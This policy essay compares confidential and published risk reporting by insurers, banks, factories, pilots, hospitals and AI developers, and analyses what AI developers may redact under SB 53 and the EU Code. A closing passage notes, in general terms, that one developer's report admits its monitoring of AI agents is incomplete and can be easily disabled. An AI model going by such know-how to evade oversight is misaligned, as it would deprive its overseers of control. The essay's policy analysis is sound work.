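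Insurers' ORSA reports have stronger protection in the United States, but for a different reason. Under the NAIC model act, nobody can obtain the insurance department's copy through a public-records request, a subpoena or discovery (the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain documents), and private litigants cannot use it as evidence. The act justifies this on the grounds that the report contains trade secrets and that publishing it could cause competitive harm, and does not mention candour. *California Insurance Code Section 935.1* contains the same finding. For AI developers' internal-use summaries, the California Legislature justified confidentiality on public safety grounds instead.

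The ORSA act's wording is weak evidence that anyone studied how secrecy affects ORSA. NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668) FAQs* explains that more than a dozen model laws, including the ORSA act, generally follow a confidentiality template from 1999. But Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012) reports that industry groups helped draft the act and that the NAIC expected it to satisfy insurers' concerns about confidentiality, which suggests that insurers did expect publication to harm them.

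Another model law is closer to the argument from candour. The *Insurance Compliance Self-Evaluative Privilege Model Act* (1998), from NCOIL, a council of state legislators, creates a privilege for insurers' voluntary audits of their own compliance. Its stated purpose is to encourage these audits, so it deals with firms that might otherwise not look for problems as well as those that might hide what they find.

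### A small model of honesty

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a firm knows that its risk is high. An honest report costs it s through the regulator's reaction and, if published, a further p through the public's reaction. A false report costs nothing unless someone detects it. This happens with probability d, and the firm then loses F. Honesty pays if

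s + p ≤ d × F

Suppose s = 10 and F = 100, and that p is zero when reports are confidential and 30 when they are public. With confidential reports, honesty is in the firm's interest if d is at least 0.10. With public reports, d must be at least 0.40.

| Case | Chance of detection | Cost of honesty | Expected cost of a false report | Which pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 0.15 | 10 | 15 | Honesty |
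| Published, with no more detection | 0.15 | 40 | 15 | A false report |
| Published, with more detection | 0.45 | 40 | 45 | Honesty |
| Confidential, but the regulator's reaction costs 50 | 0.15 | 50 | 15 | A false report |

Prescott's argument fits the first two rows. But if publication raises the chance of detection from 0.15 to 0.45, the firm is better off being honest whether or not it publishes. The dispute is therefore largely about whether publication raises the chance of detection enough to offset the extra cost. With these numbers, the increase would have to be at least 25 percentage points.

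Higher penalties could also make up the difference. In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), the financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt reply that penalties are necessary anyway, because in Prescott's own analysis banks have reasons to mislead supervisors even under confidentiality. They add that he leaves out the benefits of market discipline. They would publish the ratings and raise the penalties. In the example, if the probability of detection stayed at 0.15, the penalty F would have to rise from 100 to about 267.

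The model slightly overstates how effective confidentiality is, because it leaves out leaks. Tahyar (2019) told a US Senate committee that leaks of confidential supervisory information were increasing. If there is a 10% chance of a leak that costs the firm a further 30, the expected cost of an honest confidential report rises from 10 to 13.

The model also allows only honest or false reports, but a nervous firm is more likely to tone a report down than to falsify it. Vague wording is harder to prove misleading than a false number, so the chance of detection is probably lower, whoever reads the report.

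### Firms may fear the regulator more than the public

A confidential report can be bland because the regulator can act on it. In the table's last row, the regulator's reaction alone is enough to deter honesty. If the supervisor turned the coastal managers' €160 million estimate into a requirement, their insurer would have to find another €10 million, so the managers would have a reason to report a lower figure.

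Solvency II reduces this problem by not letting the ORSA set a capital requirement automatically. That rule may encourage candour as much as confidentiality does, since firms have less to lose by admitting a weakness to the supervisor.

California's Office of Emergency Services cannot stop a developer from using or releasing a model, so developers have less to fear from admitting a risk to the office. But this also means the office can do less with what it learns, which weakens the claim that it needs the information more than the public does.

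A regulator with strong powers may not use them either. Mehran and Spatt cite congressional testimony that the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank struggled for more than 18 months before it failed in 2023, and argue that examiners often delay downgrading a bank for fear of being wrong. Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge the argument that publication may force supervisors to act earlier. They suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails, but an audit after a catastrophe caused by AI would come too late to help the victims.

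### Silence can look suspicious

Publishing an admission does a firm little extra harm if outsiders already assume the worst about firms that keep quiet. If p in the example were 5 instead of 30, a firm facing a detection rate of 0.15 would be better off being honest in public.

In theory, a firm's silence can reveal its risk. Suppose five AI developers have risk levels from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and outsiders don't know which developer has which level. If all five keep quiet, outsiders assume the average, 3, for each. The developers at 1 and 2 are better than that, so they publish. The average of the other three is 4, so the developer at 3 publishes too. The developer at 4 then publishes because outsiders would otherwise assume 4.5. Only the developer at 5 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its level. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this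 result, known as unravelling, in 1981.

Prescott and Slivinski use unravelling to argue for stricter secrecy. If banks could publish their ratings, those with good ratings would do so, and nearly all the others would have to follow. A supervisor that wants to keep ratings secret must therefore stop banks from publishing them, as US law does. Solvency II and SB 53 do not stop firms from publishing their own assessments. If unravelling occurred among insurers and AI developers, the confidentiality of their reports would protect only firms with nothing favourable to publish, and even those firms would arouse suspicion by not publishing.

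But unravelling depends on several conditions, and AI risk reports often fail to meet them:

- Firms can stay silent but cannot lie. This is fairly realistic for a bank, because the supervisor writes the rating. A developer writes its own verdict and could publish a falsely reassuring one.
- Outsiders know that the firm has the information. They may not know that a developer has a powerful internal model, or whether it has tested the model.
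- Publishing costs little. If it costs a developer the equivalent of 0.75 of a risk level in lost trade secrets, the developer at 4 stays silent, because publishing would improve its reputation by only 0.5.
- Readers agree on what counts as bad news. Investors may welcome a very capable model that worries everyone else.

Redactions also make silence harder to interpret. A redacted passage may have described a serious risk or contained a password, which a careful developer has good reason to remove.

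### Lawsuits can reach unpublished reports

Confidentiality makes an admission less damaging to a firm only while the admission stays confidential. SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but it does not bar litigants from seeking them by subpoena or discovery, although other rules of evidence might. The NAIC model act does bar litigants from obtaining the insurance department's copies this way, but it does not expressly protect the copy in the insurer's own files. It provides only that the insurer does not lose any existing privilege by giving the report to the commissioner.

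The OCC proposal makes a similar distinction. Simpson Thacher explains that a bank's business plan could be confidential supervisory information in the OCC's files but not in the bank's own. This exception to confidentiality does not cover documents a bank prepared for the regulator in response to supervision. A frank memo managers wrote for themselves could therefore be easier for litigants to obtain than the polished report based on it. Simpson Thacher doubts that the distinction will be clear when an internal document discusses regulatory problems.

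US courts have also let litigants see records that banks and regulators expected to stay secret. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended* describes two cases:

- In Kentucky, a federal court held that federal regulators' examination records had no protection, because the case turned on state law and Kentucky did not treat them as privileged. The parties then settled, and the decision no longer stands.
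- In Texas, a federal court allowed discovery of a West Virginia regulator's records, although West Virginia's own law would have kept them secret.

In a third case, about terrorist financing and the Bank of China, a judge found good cause to override the privilege. According to Mondaq, she reasoned that communications with the OCC might show whether the bank knew its controls had been criticized.

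Candid records are especially useful to a plaintiff. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit noted that litigants may have "no satisfactory substitute" for examination reports, which can record events objectively as they happen. A firm's lawyers may therefore advise managers to write less down even if the regulator never publishes anything. But discovery can also expose a false report by turning up internal files that contradict it. In the model, lawsuits raise both the cost of honesty and the chance of detection, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

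### A fine of at most $1 million

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it appears to cover the confidential summaries too. But the California Legislature capped the penalty at $1 million per violation. A company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day. If an honest assessment would cost it one day's revenue, the fine alone would not make honesty the less expensive choice, even if detection were certain. With a detection rate of 0.45, the expected fine would exceed the cost of an honest report only if that cost were below $450,000.

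A developer that lies could lose more than the capped penalty. False summaries in all four quarters of a year could count as four violations, and a developer that lost a case might also lose customers, staff and the trust of legislators. Still, most of the deterrent for the largest developers would have to come from these other losses.

The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This rightly protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect a developer that never ran a test that would have revealed the problem, if a court considers that omission reasonable. In that case, a larger fine would do little to make developers look harder for risks.

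### How much publication adds to detection

Whether publication exposes a false report depends on what it lets readers check. In an earlier CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), Mehran and Spatt suggest that outsiders might have raised the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank if they had known more about its investments and uninsured deposits. But they concede that publishing the supervisors' assessments would probably not have helped, because the assessments were inadequate. An AI developer's verdict that its risk is "low" is similarly hard to challenge. Outsiders can check more if they also have the test methods and results. They can also repeat some tests themselves if the model has been released, but not if only the developer's staff can use it.

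Publication could even make it harder for supervisors to detect risks. Goldstein and Sapra, who on balance favour publishing bank stress tests, warn that traders may gather less information of their own once the results are public. Supervisors could then get fewer warnings from market prices. This seems a smaller worry for AI, because AI developers' risks have no comparable market price.

For internal models, employees are probably more likely than outsiders to notice a false report. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But an employee who knows a test's results cannot report that a summary misrepresents them unless she has seen the summary.

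Suppose five employees know the true result, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting a false summary if they read it. If only one of them sees the confidential summary, the chance that someone reports it is 10%. If the developer publishes the summary and all five read it, the chance is about 41%, just enough to make honesty the developer's better option in the example above. The real increase would probably be smaller, because colleagues influence one another. Showing the confidential summary to all five would achieve the same increase without publication.

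## Evidence on whether confidentiality produces candour

The cost model in the previous section can favour either confidentiality or publication, depending on the numbers. Testing which is right would mean comparing an insurer's ORSA report with what the same insurer would have written about the same risks for publication. Outside researchers can't do this because they don't have access to ORSA reports. Supervisors have both the ORSA report and the SFCR, but the two have different requirements, so an insurer may have left a worry out of the SFCR only because it didn't have to include it.

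Confidentiality has not guaranteed good ORSA reports. When EIOPA reviewed insurers' early ORSAs in 2017, it called for better stress tests and more attention to risks outside the standard formula. This suggests that some insurers were writing generic reports even for their supervisors.

The closest evidence on candour comes from factories, airlines, hospitals and a central bank. In the first three, the law often combines confidentiality with protection from punishment, so if people admit more, either could be the reason. An AI developer that sends a risk report to a regulator instead of publishing it gets only confidentiality, so the two effects need to be separated.

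### Factories that audit themselves

In the 1990s, more than 20 US states passed laws to encourage companies to audit their own compliance with pollution rules. These laws offered two kinds of protection. Privilege keeps the audit report secret, so that opponents cannot obtain it or use it in court. Immunity removes some or all of the penalty if the company reports a violation and corrects it. Privilege can go further than the confidentiality of an ORSA report, because it may keep the audit from the regulator as well as the public.

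The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in more than 30 states to find out whether the laws worked. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws Have No Impact*, give the results for states with an audit law, states with only an official policy on audits, and states with neither:

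| | Audit law | Policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories carrying out audits | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Factories carrying out audits four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

The disclosure rates were almost identical, and none of the differences in auditing was statistically significant. Of the managers who knew their state had an audit law, 62% thought it had made no difference to their company's audits.

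The survey could have missed a modest effect. If the auditing factories were split evenly among the three groups, each group had about 260, and the difference between two groups had a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The question about disclosure also covered a factory's whole history, so a disclosure made long before the state passed its law counted the same as one made because of the law. Only 41% of the factories approached took part. The EPA, which had opposed these laws for a decade, paid for the survey and employed Stoner and Miller, although it did not write the questions.

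The survey also combined privilege and immunity, which Short and Toffel (2005) separated in *Turning Themselves In*. They studied which facilities reported violations under the EPA's Audit Policy, a national programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. They found some evidence that state immunity laws made disclosure more likely, and no evidence that privilege laws did. Facilities were also more likely to disclose if they were large, if inspectors had visited recently or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny.

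This is the most direct evidence against relying on secrecy, but it does not prove that secrecy has no effect. A state privilege law may do little to reassure a company that is admitting violations to a federal agency. The laws also protected companies mainly from regulators and courts, whereas an AI developer may worry more about its customers and rivals.

### Less pollution, or less reporting?

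Evidence from a study of pollution is more favourable to privilege. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) tracked toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, controlling for lasting differences between industries and states and for nationwide changes. Privilege was associated with emissions 15.7% lower in one model and 8.1% lower in another. Complete immunity was associated with emissions 11.7% or 4.5% higher, depending on the model.

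Guerrero and Innes attribute the difference to the incentives each protection creates. Privilege encourages companies to carry out audits, which help them find and fix problems. Complete immunity does this too, but it also gives companies less reason to avoid violations in the first place. Laws that only reduced the penalty were associated with lower emissions in all their models, though the association was not always statistically significant.

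Most states with complete immunity also had privilege. Added together, the two estimates imply that a state with both would have emissions about 4% lower than a state with neither.

The study is the best support for secrecy in any of these fields, but it does not measure candour. The explanation depends on privilege leading to more audits, and the survey found no sign of that. The factories also reported their own emissions, so if privilege made companies less open in general, reported emissions could fall while real emissions stayed the same.

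### Confessing to the small things

Counting disclosures is a poor way to measure candour, because companies choose what to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations companies disclosed, but only 17.0% of those the EPA found. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 violations for not telling the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

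Missing paperwork can be serious, since a fire crew might need to know that a site stores acid. But judging by the fines the EPA proposed before any discount, the disclosed violations seemed less serious than others. This is partly because the EPA's disclosure policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm, so companies had little reason to use it for their worst problems.

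In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. This is a sensible reward if disclosure is a sign of a well-run company. But if companies disclose mostly minor violations, they may be able to reduce scrutiny easily. A regulator of AI developers could likewise be mistaken to trust a company because it had admitted many minor violations.

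Stoner and Miller describe two EPA campaigns that relied on the threat of inspection. In 1996 the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills, offered lower penalties for disclosure and announced inspections for the following year. Twelve of the companies disclosed violations. In Missouri, 45 companies with rock-crushing plants came forward during a three-month offer and paid an average of about $20,000. The EPA then pursued companies that had kept quiet, and the last case settled for about $400,000. With penalties of those sizes, confessing has the lower expected cost if the chance of detection is more than 5%.

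Neither campaign had a comparison group, and two EPA officials chose them as examples. Even so, many companies admitted violations because they wanted a discount and feared an inspection, and Stoner and Miller do not mention any promise of secrecy.

### What pilots report

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

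The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Most come from pilots, but air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics also use it.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the system protects people who report. Staff remove anything that could identify the reporter, send back the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name, and destroy the original. NASA says that the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also agrees not to fine the reporter or suspend their licence if all these conditions hold:

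- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The number of reports shows that people will use a system like this, but not whether they use it for the confidentiality or the waiver. A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude has a good reason to file even a report with very little detail, because the returned strip proves that she filed in time. The number also doesn't show what share of incidents people report, because nobody has a full count of incidents.

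The ASRS also differs from confidential supervision in that it hides who wrote a report but publishes much of the content, in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. The supervisor knows who wrote an ORSA report, and the public does not see its content. The success of the ASRS is therefore not evidence for keeping the content of AI risk reports from the public.

Giving AI developers the same anonymity as pilots would be hard. In February 2026 the ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots, so a report without a name could have come from many different people. There are few frontier developers, and test results for an unreleased model might be enough to identify the company. A regulator also has to know which company wrote a report before acting on it.

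A company's report is also the work of many people. A pilot can report an incident to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) without asking anyone's permission, while a manager's worry about a model may pass through several colleagues and a lawyer before it reaches the company's report. The ASRS is a better precedent for reports by AI developers' employees than for reports by the developers themselves, because employees could describe a problem to a neutral body without exposing themselves.

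### Doctors who review their colleagues

In medical peer review, a hospital's doctors judge whether their colleagues are fit to practise there. A doctor who criticises a colleague may be sued. In an Oregon case, the partners of a clinic took part in reviewing a doctor who had refused to join them. He sued for unfair competition, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which was then trebled by law.

A 1986 US federal law gives reviewers qualified immunity from damages claims but does not stop litigants from obtaining the review documents (The Federal Lawyer, 2013). Many states also protect reviewers by making the documents privileged.

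In *State Medical Peer Review*, whose subtitle begins "High Cost But No Benefit", Scheutzow (1999) tested whether stronger legal protection for reviewers led to more effective review. She compared states with stronger and weaker protection by how many sanctions their hospitals reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a national register of action against doctors.

Scheutzow acknowledges a weakness in her measure. Good review could lead to fewer reports, because a hospital that spots a struggling doctor early and arranges more training may never have to impose a sanction. She assumed that more review would mean more sanctions because hospitals were reporting so few. Legal protection is also limited, because a doctor who criticises a colleague may lose that colleague's referrals, and neither secrecy in court nor immunity from lawsuits can prevent this.

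The data bank is confidential, since only certain organisations can consult it. Hospitals must report to it when they restrict a doctor's right to practise for more than 30 days because of competence or conduct, but Public Citizen, a campaign group, describes widespread under-reporting. If that is right, a legal duty and restricted access together were not enough to make hospitals report. A hospital could also avoid the duty by limiting the restriction to 30 days.

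More secrecy would not help when people fail to recognise a problem or misjudge it, rather than fear reporting it. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that staff had entered only about 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients into their hospitals' internal reporting systems, partly because they did not realise they should report them. Doctors who try to judge colleagues frankly may also get it wrong. Scheutzow cites a review which found that doctors agreed about the quality of care only slightly more often than chance would predict.

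### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee provides a cleaner test of secrecy, because its members' protection from punishment did not change. Staff had taped the committee's meetings for years to help them write the minutes, and members generally believed the staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 it emerged that transcripts still existed, and the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said before and after they knew the public would eventually read their words.

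*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members of the US Federal Open Market Committee became less willing to voice disagreement after the committee decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings. This supports the argument for confidentiality, because publishing transcripts presumably did not make the members agree more.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found a benefit as well. They used software to measure what members talked about, and compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. After the change, newer members seemed to prepare better and drew on more data when describing the economy, but they also conformed more when debating policy. A measure of how much members influenced one another suggested that the better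 preparation outweighed the greater conformity.

The evidence comes from one committee and one change in disclosure, so other events around 1993 could explain some of the results. Comparing newer and experienced members reduces this problem but does not remove it. The five-year delay in publication probably also weakened the effect, so an AI developer that had to publish its report immediately might be more cautious.

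The Federal Reserve studies also concern live discussion, whereas a risk report is a document that managers have had time to polish. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is the meeting where staff debate whether a model is safe to release. A law could require the developer to publish the meeting's conclusions and reasons but not its minutes. This might keep much of the benefit of better preparation while leaving staff free to disagree in private, though the studies did not test that arrangement.

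### Bad news in AI developers' public reports

AI developers sometimes publish unwelcome facts about themselves. In 2026, Anthropic publicly admitted its doubts about the threshold for automating research, revealed that it had a stronger unreleased model and raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

These cases show that the prospect of publication does not always keep bad news out of a report, but not how often it does. Suppose ten developers publish risk reports and two of them admit that a safeguard failed. Readers would see the same two admissions whether only those two developers had a failure or all ten did and eight kept quiet.

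All three admissions also come from the same company, and other developers may behave differently. The news about the unreleased model was not purely damaging, since investors may have welcomed it.

METR has read a fuller, unpublished version of one section of the February report. Comparing it with the published section could show what Anthropic removed. But Anthropic wrote the fuller version knowing that most of it would become public. If managers left out a concern for that reason, it would be missing from both versions, so the comparison would not show what they would have told a regulator in private.

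California's Office of Emergency Services may be able to make a better comparison, because it has two accounts of the same risk when a developer's public report and confidential internal-use summary cover the same model. If the confidential summaries regularly contained serious concerns that the public reports left out, this would be direct evidence that developers are more candid in private. The office would have to allow for passages that developers removed on security grounds, and a summary might contain less than the public report only because it is shorter. New York's office could include the results of a similar comparison in its annual report.

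### Secrecy, lighter punishment and inspection

The table separates the evidence for secrecy from the evidence for lighter punishment.

| Evidence | Does it support secrecy? | Does it support lighter punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 988 factories | No, but it could have missed a modest effect | No, with the same weakness |
| Short and Toffel on disclosure to the EPA | No | Yes, to some extent |
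| Guerrero and Innes on pollution | Yes, indirectly | Yes for reduced penalties, though less certainly; no for complete immunity |
| Aviation reports | Only for the reporter's identity, and only together with the waiver | Only together with anonymity |
| Medical peer review | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Federal Reserve transcripts | Yes for open disagreement; no for preparation | Not tested |
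| AI developers' public reports | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these studies shows that a company writes a more honest assessment of its own risks when only a regulator will read it. The case for reducing penalties is a little stronger, as long as companies still have something to lose. The evidence from factories also suggests that the prospect of inspection encourages disclosure, since companies disclosed more when they had reason to expect one.

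Insurers' ORSA reports are confidential, but supervisors also check them, and a report cannot automatically raise an insurer's capital requirement. If insurers are candid in these reports, confidentiality may therefore not be the main reason. California also keeps developers' internal-use summaries confidential, but the office that receives them has no routine way to check them.

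## What may be left out of a public risk report

A law that makes firms publish their risks has to let them leave some things out. An insurer may have promised a business partner to keep a contract secret, and an AI developer may know how someone could get past its safeguards. Solvency II, California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice all allow omissions. The insurance rules allow them to protect firms and their business partners, and the AI rules also allow them to protect the public from readers who might misuse the information.

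### What insurers may withhold

Article 53 of Solvency II, which EIOPA's *Report on solvency and financial condition* reproduces, lets an insurer omit information from its SFCR, with the supervisor's permission, if disclosing it would give competitors a "significant undue advantage" or if the insurer owes secrecy to its policyholders or to someone else it does business with. The insurer must state in the SFCR that it has left something out and why.

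Permission to leave information out of the public report lasts only as long as the reason for it. Article 299 of the delegated regulation, which appears in EIOPA's *Solvency and financial condition report*, requires the insurer to tell the supervisor as soon as the reason no longer applies. An insurer that had permission to omit a planned product would probably lose it once the product was on sale.

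An insurer also cannot withhold the description of its capital on either ground. From 30 January 2027, the European Union's amended Article 53(4) extends this rule to the insurer's risk profile and whether it has material exposure to climate change. Insurers can still ask to omit details of their business, governance or valuation methods.

If the coastal insurer's contract with reinsurer A contained a confidentiality clause, the insurer could currently ask for permission to leave its dependence on A out of the SFCR. Ending that option seems right, because two firms could otherwise hide a risk from policyholders just by agreeing to keep their contract secret.

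No one seems to have published figures on how often insurers use Article 53. Someone could compile them, because every insurer with permission has to disclose the omission, but that would mean searching more than 2,000 reports. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether supervisors grant permission freely.

### What AI developers may remove

Under SB 53, developers decide for themselves what to redact. They may remove what is "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and they must keep the original for five years. The Attorney General could later argue that a redaction was unnecessary, but would first need a reason to suspect this, because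 the state does not automatically receive the original.

SB 53 does not specify any information that developers must always publish. On a literal reading, a developer could redact even the result of a risk assessment if it could show that public safety required the redaction.

"Necessary" is a strict test for redactions, but developers may seldom have to meet it, because SB 53 requires only summaries of their risk assessments, and any summary leaves out most of the original. A developer that would rather not discuss a particular test can leave it out of the summary and have no redaction to explain. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures. Leaving too much out of a summary could do the same, and readers would be less likely to notice. The ban on misleading statements sets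 some limit, since a summary that left out the only alarming result might well mislead.

The European Commission's Code lets developers remove material that would weaken safety or security measures if published. It also lets them remove "sensitive commercial information", which seems broader than SB 53's trade secrets. For instance, a developer's dependence on one cloud provider might be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret. The Code does not require developers to mark what they remove or give reasons. The only content it requires them to publish is a high-level description of results and protections, and only when it requires a summary.

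SB 53's redaction clause covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so Anthropic's own policy probably governs redactions in its Risk Reports. The policy allows redactions on more grounds than SB 53 does, including people's privacy and contracts with third parties, and Anthropic does not present the list as complete. But the company promises to disclose every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly.

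| | Solvency II from 2027 | SB 53 | EU Code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial ground | Significant undue advantage to competitors | Trade secrets | Sensitive commercial information | Proprietary information |
| Secrecy owed to others | Yes | Only if federal or state law requires it | Not listed | Yes, including under contracts |
| Danger from the information | Not listed | Public safety, cybersecurity, national security | Weaker safety or security measures | Public safety |
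| Who decides | Supervisor | Developer | Developer, in practice | Developer |
| Does the reader learn of the gap? | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons as far as is safe | No duty to say | Yes, usually with a brief reason |
| What the firm must always include | Capital, risk profile, climate exposure | Nothing listed | High-level results and protections, if a summary is due | Nothing listed |

Prior permission would be harder to arrange for AI. An insurer writes one SFCR a year, whereas a developer may release several models a year and must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys each one. A regulator with few staff would either delay releases or approve redactions without much thought. It could instead let developers redact first, then order them to restore a passage if it disagreed. The regulator would still make the final decision, as insurance supervisors do under Article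 53.

### When the information is the danger

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns developers about information hazards and attention hazards. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as a description of how to get past a model's safeguards. An attention hazard arises when the facts are already public but a report draws the wrong people's attention to them.

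News about an insurer can do harm too. If customers learn that a life insurer is weak, many may cash in their policies, which could weaken it further. Under Article 53, insurers cannot withhold information for this reason, and they must publish information about their capital. A customer who cashes in her policy has every right to protect her own savings, whereas someone who uses an AI developer's report to get past its safeguards has no such claim to the information.

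Trade secrets are different because publishing them mostly harms the developer. If a developer publishes a way to misuse its model, the harm falls on other people, so the public has its own reason to want that passage removed. This makes safety a better justification for redacting than commercial interest, but also one that is easier to abuse, because readers cannot judge how dangerous a passage is without seeing it.

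### A test case: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help people without specialist training to plan a biological weapon. It recruits 40 volunteers and lets half use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Experts mark their written plans out of 100. The group with the model averages 55 and the other group 35. Individual marks in each group have a standard deviation of 15, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 30 points. The developer concludes that the model gives real help.

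To decide what the public report should include, it helps to divide the finding into the conclusion, the developer's confidence in it, the method and the content.

The conclusion that the model gives real help with biological weapons is not a trade secret and reveals nothing about the developer's security. The public-safety ground for leaving it out is weak too, because the conclusion does not describe a technique. Publishing it might attract attackers to this particular model, which would matter if the model were on sale and its safeguards had a known weakness. That would be a reason to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and then publish. Developers do publish conclusions of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August report acknowledged that its models may give significant help to relevant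 threat actors, though not enough to meet its threshold for novel weapons.

A conclusion can be hazardous if it is too specific. If the report named the stage of the work where the model helped most, an attacker would learn where to use the model. The developer can avoid this by stating the conclusion in general terms.

Confidence means how sure the developer is, and why. Here the report would give the number of volunteers and the interval from 10 to 30. If each group had contained only five people, with the same averages and spread, the interval would have run from about −2 to 42, and the developer could not have ruled out that the model made no difference. Readers need these figures to judge the conclusion, and an attacker could do almost nothing with them. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report notable disagreements about what the results mean, and how long they had to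 interpret the results before release. A developer might find it embarrassing to admit that its staff disagreed or had only two days, but embarrassment is not a ground for leaving something out under SB 53 or the Code.

The method is harder to decide on, because only parts of it are safe to publish. Readers should know which version of the model the developer tested, how the experts marked the plans and how often they agreed. They should also know whether the model's safeguards were switched on, because a low score with safeguards on would show little about what someone who got past them could achieve. None of this would help an attacker much. The techniques that testers used to get the best work out of the model might help an attacker, and they might also be trade secrets.

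Another reason to withhold test questions, which none of these rules mentions explicitly, is that questions posted online may end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well on the test from memory. The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into training data. A developer could probably cite public safety as grounds for withholding the questions under SB 53, since a test whose questions have leaked might miss a real danger.

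The dangerous content consists of the detailed tasks, the volunteers' best plans and the model's answers. The public-safety ground for leaving material out clearly covers all of it. The EU Code mentions only the developer's own safety and security measures, not dangerous content, but a high-level summary doesn't need to include such content anyway. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave such details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

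An AI law could therefore follow Article 53(4) and specify information that must always be published, in this case the conclusion and the developer's confidence in it. Publishing both here would do little to help an attacker, and without them the public would not know that the developer had found a danger.

### What developers have redacted

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives two reasons for its redactions. Publishing some passages would "directly increase misuse-related risk". Others are commercially sensitive, and the company did not think the public benefit justified revealing them. SB 53 does not require companies to weigh the public benefit before redacting trade secrets, so this is a useful addition. Anthropic's April report on its Mythos Preview model repeats these reasons but drops the word "directly". The new wording allows more redactions,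 though the change may just be careless editing.

Readers cannot tell from a general statement at the front of a report which reason applies to which passage. The table of contents in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". It comes between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It may also be about security, but readers can't confirm that from the contents page. A title such as "Security of internal systems" would have given them some idea of what was missing and probably would not have helped an attacker.

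The company divided the material better in one part of its August report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the public version discloses that monitoring does not cover all use of the company's AI agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. The specific weaknesses are only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Keeping them out of training data is an unusual reason for redaction but a sensible one, since a future model trained on the report might learn how to evade the monitoring. The blog describes the decision as reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

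Another redaction in the same report is harder to defend. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents. The Next Web reports that the review criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident, which the model rated among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. The review suggested publishing a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out. A 24-minute review by the company's own model is hardly independent, but readers did at least learn from it that something important was missing, which they could not have learned from the redaction alone.

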